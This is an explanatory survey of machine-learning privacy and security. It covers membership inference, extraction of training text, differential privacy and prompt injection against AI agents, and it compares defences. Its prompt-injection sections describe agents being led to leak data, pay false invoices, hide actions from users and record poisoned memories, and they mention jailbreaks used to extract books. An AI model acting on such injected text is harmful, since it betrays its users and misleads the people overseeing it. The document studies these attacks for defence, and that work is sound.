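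In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Yeom and colleagues described this attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). Shokri and colleagues had already used a more elaborate method in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Their attacker trains "shadow models" on data similar to the target's. Because he knows which records each shadow model trained on, he can train a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on those records from its outputs on others, and then apply it to the target. Yeom's threshold attack came close to the accuracy of this method.

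Both methods have trouble with records that are easy to predict. A model may be very confident about a typical record it has never seen, and less confident about a strange one it trained on. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues therefore measures how much difference training on a record makes to that record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. He converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct label to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and fits one normal curve to each half. He then calculates

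Λ = (density of the target's value among models trained with the record) / (density among models trained without it).

Suppose the bank's model is 98% confident about an unusual borrower, which is 3.89 in log-odds. Shadow models trained with her record average 4.0, and those trained without it average 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The observed value is about six times as likely if her record was in the training data. For a typical borrower, the two averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. The same 98% then gives a ratio of about 1, so the spy learns almost nothing. People with unusual records are therefore more exposed than everyone else.

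The attack takes some computation but is feasible for small models. Carlini's team used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10. At six minutes each, training them one after another takes about 26 hours.

### Why false positives matter

Researchers used to report how often an attack correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data, when half the records were. Yeom's threshold attack was right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack was most confident were in the training data, only 48% were. The attack was good at recognising pictures that had not been in the training data, which is of little use to a spy who wants to identify those that had.

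Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should instead report the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Yeom's attack identified no members on CIFAR-10, Shokri's identified 0.3%, and the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4%. The likelihood-ratio attack's overall accuracy of 63.8% was only slightly higher than the others'. At the same false-positive rate, it identified 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 but only 1.4% on a small language model.

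Low false-positive rates matter even more when few people are members. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 adults are in the bank's loan data. An attack that identifies 60% of members and wrongly identifies 40% of everyone else produces 600 correct names and 39,600 wrong ones, so each person it names has a 1.5% chance of being a member. An attack that identifies 8.4% of members and wrongly identifies 0.1% of everyone else produces 84 correct names and 99 wrong ones, so almost half of the people it names are members.

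### Membership inference on large language models

Membership inference is much less effective on large language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models usually train on more data and go through it fewer times, so each text leaves a weaker trace. Training even one shadow model of that size is also too expensive for most attackers.

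In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to find out whether a well-funded attacker would do better. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 128 shadow models per attack, the likelihood-ratio attack always had an AUC below 0.7 on models that had seen a typical amount of data once, and it reached 0.553 on the largest model.

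Training on the same data more than once made the attack stronger. When the researchers trained a model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The bank's loan model was trained with many passes over a small dataset, so it would probably be an easier target than a large language model.

The predictions for individual texts were also unstable, and could change from "member" to "non-member" when the order of the training data changed. Even among the 1,000 texts that one attack ranked as the most likely members, 287 had not been in the training data.

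Some earlier papers reported better results, but on flawed tests. These tests counted texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer subjects or vocabulary. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes how a classifier that checked only which words occurred, without using the language model, was almost perfect on such tests. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing texts used before a fixed point in a model's training with texts used after it.

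Newer membership inference attacks have produced broadly similar results. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The best AUC was 0.68, and results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but not beyond. When members and non-members came from different sources, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

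A spy who wants to know whether a particular letter was in a large model's training data will usually get an unreliable answer. The letter may still be exposed, because an attack that performs poorly on average can work well on a few texts.

### Getting the text itself

Extraction can succeed where membership inference is weak, and a text vulnerable to one attack may not be vulnerable to the other. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that their membership inference attack had correctly identified as part of the training data, and estimated that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

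Carlini and colleagues first recovered individual training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in work published in 2021. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a strange, repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT produce training text, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction, because a shorter match may be a coincidence.

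*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest results on more recent commercial models. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue, then kept asking for more. Two refused until the researchers used a simple jailbreak, which tries random variations of the request until one works. The team counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

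| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank their safety. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and for most of the copyrighted books they extracted 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the method failed at the first step. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

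In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced single passages of more than 460 words, and the paper reports that they recovered up to 85–90% of some books.

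Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the headline percentage. Cooper, a co-author of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, objects that the percentage counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries also contain names and phrases from the book, so a capable model could produce short matches without having memorised anything. One of Liu's own comparisons supports this objection. Liu's paper treats a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on artificial stories as a case of minimal extraction, yet that model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

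Cooper also criticised Liu and colleagues' paper for not reporting how long the matches were, but it now includes a breakdown. For models trained on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence for most books, but GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words, which chance cannot explain.

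Refusals do little to protect the underlying data. Liu's team compared two versions of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The raw version readily reproduced books, while the version trained as an assistant hardly did. Fine-tuning the assistant on novels by Haruki Murakami brought most of the text back, so the assistant training had mainly suppressed text that was still recoverable from the parameters.

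*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) lists repetition in the training data, model size and prompt length among the main influences on memorisation. A popular novel appears on the web many times, while a bank customer's letter may appear once, so the results for famous books probably exaggerate the danger to most private records. Personal details can still leak. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent GPT-J, an older open model, 5,000 blank email headers, and its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers checked each address against that data because language models also invent plausible ones.

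### What differential privacy promises

A failed attack doesn't show that a model is private, just as a failed search for a harmful input doesn't show that it is robust. Differential privacy gives a proof instead. Let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that differ in a single record, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

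for every choice of *D*, *D*′ and *S*. The probabilities come from randomness that the developer adds to training. If ε is small, including a person's record can hardly change the chance of any outcome. The δ term is a small allowance for cases outside that limit, and developers usually make it tiny.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be the set of models for which an attack would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in *S* is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the same probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

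true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With negligible δ, the formula allows these true-positive rates:

| False-positive rate | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | No limit |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.74% | No limit |
| 0.001% | 0.0027% | 0.0074% | 3.0% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so a false-positive rate of 1% gives a meaningless limit of 2,981% on the true-positive rate. Applying the definition with *D* and *D*′ exchanged lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is no practical help. The guarantee at ε = 8 begins to matter only when the attacker tolerates a false-positive rate below about 1 in 3,000.

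The limits hold even if the attacker has the model's parameters, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset. Real attackers may be much less successful than the limits allow. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), a membership attack on a fine-tuned language model had an AUC of 0.876 without differential privacy. With differential privacy, the measured protection was the same at ε = 8 as at ε = 0.5, although the formal guarantee is much stronger at ε = 0.5. A developer might reasonably accept ε = 8 on this evidence, but would then be relying on the weakness of known attacks rather than on the proof.

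### Clipping, noise and accounting

Differentially private gradient descent makes two changes to each training step and keeps a running total of the privacy loss. Ordinary training combines the gradients of a batch of records, and one unusual record can have a large effect. The private version first calculates each record's gradient separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays the same. Adding or removing one record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most *C*.

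Next, the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to every number in the sum. The noise hides whether any one record contributed. The program then divides by the batch size and updates the parameters as usual.

Each training step reveals a little more about the records, so the developer has to track the total privacy loss. Suppose each of 100,000 steps is private with ε = 0.001. Simple addition gives a total ε of 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A standard theorem gives a total of about 2.2 if the developer accepts a δ of one in ten billion, because the losses from different steps usually partly cancel out. Choosing each batch at random also helps, since most records are absent from any given step.

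*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this method to train a language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with σ = 0.614. The batch had to be large because the noise affects every parameter, and across a billion parameters its total length is about 19,400*C*. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients is at most 1,000*C* long, so the noise would overwhelm it, but the sum of 518,000 can be much longer than the noise if the gradients point in similar directions.

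### What the guarantee costs

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
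| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's researchers say that privately trained models now perform comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Performance suffers most on general knowledge, which makes sense because an obscure fact may appear in only a few training texts, and the method limits what a model can learn from each. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

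The researchers detected no memorisation in the model trained with differential privacy when they gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text.

Differential privacy can reduce a model's performance less on smaller tasks. The non-private model in *LLM-CEG* almost memorised its fine-tuning data and became poor at predicting general text, with a perplexity of about 180. Differential privacy reduced this to between 119 and 122. A bank that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand letters might get a similar benefit, although a better non-private training schedule could also have prevented the damage in *LLM-CEG*.

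### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document can span several records, and a person may appear in thousands. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. ε grows in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 7.4% for one copy to about 55% for two, and with three there is no limit. These are worst cases, and the memorisation test suggests that actual leakage is much lower. But to protect each customer rather than each payment, the bank should treat all of a customer's payments as one record.

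Differential privacy doesn't hide general patterns either. If the bank's model learns that people who miss a rent payment usually default on their loans, a spy who knows that his neighbour missed one can guess that the neighbour will probably default. He could make the same guess even if the bank had never held the neighbour's record.

The protection also covers only the stage of training in which the developer used it. Private fine-tuning on the bank's letters does not protect personal information that the model had already memorised from the web. Private training also does not protect secrets in a prompt, such as the account balance that the bank's chat assistant reads before it answers a customer, because that information never passes through training. Attackers can still trick the assistant into revealing it.

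Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but not the owner's investment in the model. If the bank trained its fraud model with differential privacy, the spy could still copy it by making 2,000 small payments.

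## What protects a language model that reads untrusted text and can act?

Attackers can trick the bank's chat assistant because it receives its developer's instructions, the customer's question and any documents it looks up as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to treat the parts differently, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. If a document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it.

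In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in text that someone else's model will read. A language model has no separate place for data, whereas a well-written database program keeps data apart from commands, so a customer's surname cannot run as a command.

The danger grows when the model is part of an agent, a system that lets it use tools such as email or a payment program. An agent can carry out an injected instruction before anyone reads its answer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser and acknowledges that this makes it a more valuable target.

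### One inbox, three attackers

Suppose the bank gives its accounts department an assistant that reads incoming email, opens internal files, sends replies, approves invoices up to $5,000 and deletes old records. Every morning an employee asks it to go through the inbox and handle anything routine. Anyone who knows the department's email address can send text that the assistant will read.

The spy sends an email with a hidden request to reply with the customer list attached. The thief sends a false invoice with a note claiming that a manager has already approved it. The rival sends an email asking the assistant to delete the records of open disputes. All three exploit the same weakness and differ only in which of the assistant's tools they target. Each might need only one email, whereas against the payment model the thief needed 200 stolen cards, the rival 500 accounts and the spy 2,000 payments.

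An attacker can commit sabotage with tools less dangerous than deletion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an assistant to check for urgent messages. An instruction injected into a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looked ordinary, so the user had no reason to look further.

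### EchoLeak and other cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and a measure that removed suspicious links. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and says there was no evidence of malicious use.

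The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had seen similar attacks on a dozen other products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, as does the assistant in the bank's accounts department.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack involving fraud and sabotage against a language model agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt injections. It practised on a simulated copy of the agent, then got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The Hacker News (2026) lists other scenarios from the same project, including fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud passwords and keys, and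 disabling two-factor login.

Researchers ran these attacks to find weaknesses, but some people have used prompt injection for their own benefit. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) mentions authors who put instructions in their scientific papers so that a language model reviewing the papers would praise them.

### Memory poisoning

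Some assistants save notes and read them in later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker uses injected text to get a false note saved. The thief's email might cause the accounts assistant to record that a supplier has changed its bank account. Even if the employee deleted the email the same day, the assistant would still read the note when the supplier's next genuine invoice arrived, and pay the thief.

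Like poisoned training data, a poisoned memory can do harm long after the attacker has gone. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the bank can remove the false note without retraining the model. It first has to find the note, which is easier if the system records which email or document each note came from.

### Why there is no small set of changes to train against

To state strict robustness for an assistant, let *u* be the user's request and *t* the untrusted text. The bank would want

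*A*(*u*, *t*) ⊆ *P*(*u*) for every *t*,

where *A* is the set of actions the assistant takes and *P* is the set that the user's request permits. An outsider can write any text that fits in an email, so there is no budget ε to limit *t*.

The number of possible texts is not the main difficulty, since developers can train image classifiers against an even larger set of inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ emails of 100 tokens. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 8/255 lets each of 3,072 colour values take up to 17 levels, which allows as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Developers can train against that set because the gradient helps them find harmful changes and because the right label usually stays the same throughout the set.

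Text has neither of these advantages. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of altered words is a poor measure of how much an email's meaning has changed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient-based attacks on language models were still unreliable, partly because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Developers also have difficulty training a model to resist attacks they can't generate reliably.

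The right response to an instruction depends on who wrote it as well as what it says. The assistant should follow "please pay the attached invoice" if it comes from the employee but not if it comes from a stranger, so no rule based on the wording alone can separate the two cases.

Some users deliberately leave decisions to the text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' requests by how much they left open. Some specified everything, such as a change of address. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as paying a bill from a file. The vaguest asked the assistant to do whatever was on a to-do list, and "Handle anything routine" would also be of this kind. A standard attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 87.5% of the time on the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds.

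### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers can tell or train a model to ignore instructions embedded in the text it reads, or filter that text first. Many of these defences did well in tests that used a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences, including some meant to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, with attacks adapted to each one. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

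The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Many image defences had failed in the same way years earlier.

Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against both about 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the request doesn't help if the injected text presents the harmful action as a step needed to fulfil it.

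Training on known attacks did no better. The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures also failed. Adversarial training gave real protection only when the developer searched for new attacks during training.

A filter is usually a smaller model that labels incoming text as safe or dangerous. Adaptive attacks got past three filters more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The successful attacks often looked like ordinary office notices. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notices.

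People were still better attackers than the automated search. On selected scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every one.

These results are for a strong attacker with ample computing power and, in the search against the filters, access to each filter's confidence score. The thief who emails the bank would see only whether he got paid. Ma and colleagues tested a more similar attacker, who learns only whether an attempt succeeded and refines each injection over six rounds. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 0.0% with the fixed attack to 28.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, it reached only 4.6%.

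Assistants also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or another filter, because the filters removed text the assistants needed. A bank might still use a milder filter to stop crude attacks, a use that Nasr and colleagues consider worthwhile, but it shouldn't rely on one to stop a thief who keeps trying.

### Training against an attacker that also learns

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a web page or email. To avoid training on a fixed list of attacks, it used an attacking model called GPT-Red, which trained alongside a varied group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). GPT-Red earned a reward for a valid attack that worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still finishing the user's task.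 As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

This resembles the min-max training of image classifiers, except that a language model, rather than a gradient search, finds the attacks. But that model can miss whole types of attack because no fixed limit on changes to the input defines which attacks it should cover.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. These appear in the user's message and try to override the developer's instructions. The model also resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests with injected text in web pages and developer tools. One type of direct attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had success rates reaching 95% or more against GPT-5.1 and still worked on the new model in somewhat under 10% of attempts. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability.

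The 0.05% figure was measured against the attacker that OpenAI had used in training, and this is the easiest kind of test to do well on. A low failure rate also protects less if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 320 attempts would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

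### How well current models resist

Dziemian and colleagues report on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

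At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the participants could read the conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action to cause. An outsider writing to the bank would have to guess both.

Those models date from 2025. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from this competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their own tests, published in November 2026, show how misleading such a figure can be. A team of 16 cooperating agents, all running on Google's leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

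| Model under attack | All of the first 150 attempts failed | All attempts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the others, but attackers still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Roughly doubling the number of attempts raised the number of scenarios in which they succeeded from 13 to 34. A bank that blocks a sender after a few suspicious emails would therefore gain real protection, as long as the attacker cannot practise on a copy of the assistant.

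The attacker's ability mattered too. When three weaker Gemini models carried out the attack, Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in every scenario. A developer who had tested it only against those models would have reported 100% instead of 87%. Stronger attacking models will probably lower the 87% as well, even if Argon doesn't change.

The tests left out some protection that customers would have. Google had switched off the defences outside the model, and the injected goals were harmless, such as recording a false blood-pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals so that a model's reluctance to do obvious harm would not count as resistance to injection. A model that records the reading might still refuse to send out a customer list. But that reluctance may not stop it from approving an invoice, which looks as harmless as recording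 the reading.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two models. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request and descriptions of the tools, without reading any untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools.

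Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from one supplier and send her a receipt. The planning model writes a program that finds the supplier's latest email, has the quarantined model read the amount and account number from the invoice, pays if the amount is under $5,000, and emails the employee a receipt. If the invoice contains a hidden request for the customer list, the quarantined model may read it, but the program has no step that opens or sends the list.

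In terms of the earlier condition, the program depends only on *u*, so the assistant cannot take a step outside it, whatever *t* contains. This guarantee doesn't require the quarantined model to be robust. No image defence in general use offers a guarantee this strong, because a certificate for a picture holds only within a stated limit.

The guarantee covers which steps the assistant can take, but not the information it uses in them. Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, such as one that depends on whether the amount is under $5,000. It can also supply a false account number, so that the program runs as planned but pays the thief. CaMeL therefore keeps track of where each value came from and can check rules before every tool call. The bank could write a rule that allows payments only to accounts in its register of suppliers.

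Microsoft's FIDES uses a related design (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and has rules about where data with each label may go. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so a persuasive email cannot change them.

### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL has to write its program before it reads any data, which is often difficult. A person would open the invoice and then decide what to do, but CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance. It can't plan for a request like "handle anything routine" without reading the emails, so the employee would have to make more precise requests.

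Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that one agent delegated to four others. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write better programs, so the loss may continue to shrink.

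*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports less favourable figures for CaMeL. It tested both systems on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing design. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and also found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models.

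Designers can reduce this drawback by changing how the agents in a system share work and information, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a limit to how much this helps. Beyond that limit, the system needs a safe way to relax its rules for particular data.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applications. The first agent read the applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent the message. An instruction hidden in the database had no effect on the first two agents' programs. But the second agent put its summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. So the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

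To fix this, the researchers made agents pass trusted instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the fix. In the 112-task test, the fix reduced the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The AgentDojo attacks were set in advance, so the 0.0% is weaker evidence than the design itself, which keeps untrusted text out of every agent's instructions.

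### Narrow permissions and confirmation

A bank that can't accept CaMeL's drawbacks can restrict the assistant's tools instead. To prevent data theft, it only has to remove one part of Willison's trifecta. If the accounts assistant could email only colleagues and had no other way to send data outside the bank, the spy's request for the customer list would fail even if the assistant tried to comply. This restriction wouldn't stop the assistant from paying the false invoice or deleting records, so the bank could also limit payments to known accounts and let the assistant archive records but not delete them.

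Permissions offer limited protection when an agent's job requires the dangerous action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an assistant with permission to send email can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. Progent, which restricts an agent's tools according to each request, protects better than a fixed list of permissions can. When Ma and colleagues attacked GPT-4o-mini adaptively, Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 52.4% to 7.7%. Across the models they tested, it also reduced the task completion rate by up to seven percentage points.

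The bank can also require the employee to confirm risky actions. Ordinary code, not the assistant, should write the confirmation message and show the actual recipient, account number and amount. A model that has followed an injected instruction may give a false account of what it is doing. If the employee had to confirm 100 actions a day, she would probably stop reading the messages, so the bank should ask only about unusual actions, such as a first payment to a new account. She could then ring the supplier on a number the bank already has, not the one in the email.

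## Which defence addresses which attack, and which defences work against each other?

The bank faces a thief, a rival and several kinds of spy, so it will probably need several defences at once. Some of these defences make other attacks easier, and a few stop each other from working.

The table rates eight defences against six attacks. "Proved" means that a mathematical proof shows the defence works against the attack within a stated limit. Data filtering applies to both training data and new inputs. Partition voting is a vote among models that each train on a separate slice of the data. System design covers measures outside the model, such as transaction limits, hidden scores and a planner that never reads untrusted text.

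| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Slowdown | Extraction | Data leakage | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partly: resists changes like those in training | Partly: weakens faint triggers but spreads false labels | No effect: the answer can stay correct | Harmful: some robust models take fewer queries to copy | Harmful: marks out training records | Partly: resists attacks like those in training |
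| Randomized smoothing | Proved: within an ℓ2 radius | Partly: blocks triggers smaller than the radius | Harmful: runs the model about 100 times per answer | No effect: still answers every query | Harmful: a related method leaked more | No effect: no radius fits free text |
| Data filtering | Partly: catches some crude changes | Partly: misses a few well-hidden records | Partly: can remove some planted puzzles | No effect: the spy needs only answers | Harmful: removing outliers exposes other records | Partly: stops crude attacks |
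| Partition voting | No effect: one change can fool most of the models | Proved: up to a set number of records | Harmful: runs every model for each answer | No effect: a spy can copy the vote | Partly: one record changes at most one vote | No effect: every model reads the same text |
| Differential privacy | Harmful: in some tests, though results conflict | Proved: for a few records | No effect: sets no limit on computation | No effect: answers still reveal the model's behaviour | Proved: for one record, if ε is small | No effect: the text is not training data |
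| Query limits | Partly: allow fewer tries | Partly: only if queries become training data | Partly: miss puzzles that honest users load | Partly: slow one account, not thousands | Partly: slow the extraction of text | Partly: allow fewer tries |
| Watermarks | No effect: only identify copies | Harmful: many need a model that memorises planted records | No effect: set no limit on computation | Partly: help to prove copying later | Harmful: probably, if trained into the model | No effect: the model still follows the text |
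| System design | Partly: limits the loss from an error | Partly: records of origin help to remove poison | Partly: caps the cost but cuts answers short | Partly: hiding scores means more queries | Partly: hiding scores gives less away | Proved: untrusted text cannot add steps |

Differential privacy is the only defence with a proof against two attacks, and no defence has a proof against slowdown or extraction. Four of the nine harmful entries concern data leakage.

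Some of the "no effect" entries follow from how the defence works, not from an experiment. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys research on the side effects of defences and lists 14 combinations of a defence and a risk that nobody seemed to have studied, including differential privacy against model theft and watermarking against evasion.

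The entries for voting are also open to dispute. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues suggest that a vote among several models could hinder model stealing and perhaps evasion, because an attack has to work on all of them, but they did not test this. An attacker trying to steal a model can record the result of a vote as easily as a single model's answer, and an input altered to fool one model often fools others that learned the same task.

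Smoothing and voting make slowdown attacks worse because they need more computation. If an attacker's image makes one run of a network use ten times the normal energy, a smoothed model that runs the network on 100 noisy copies of it could use up to 1,000 times the energy of a normal run.

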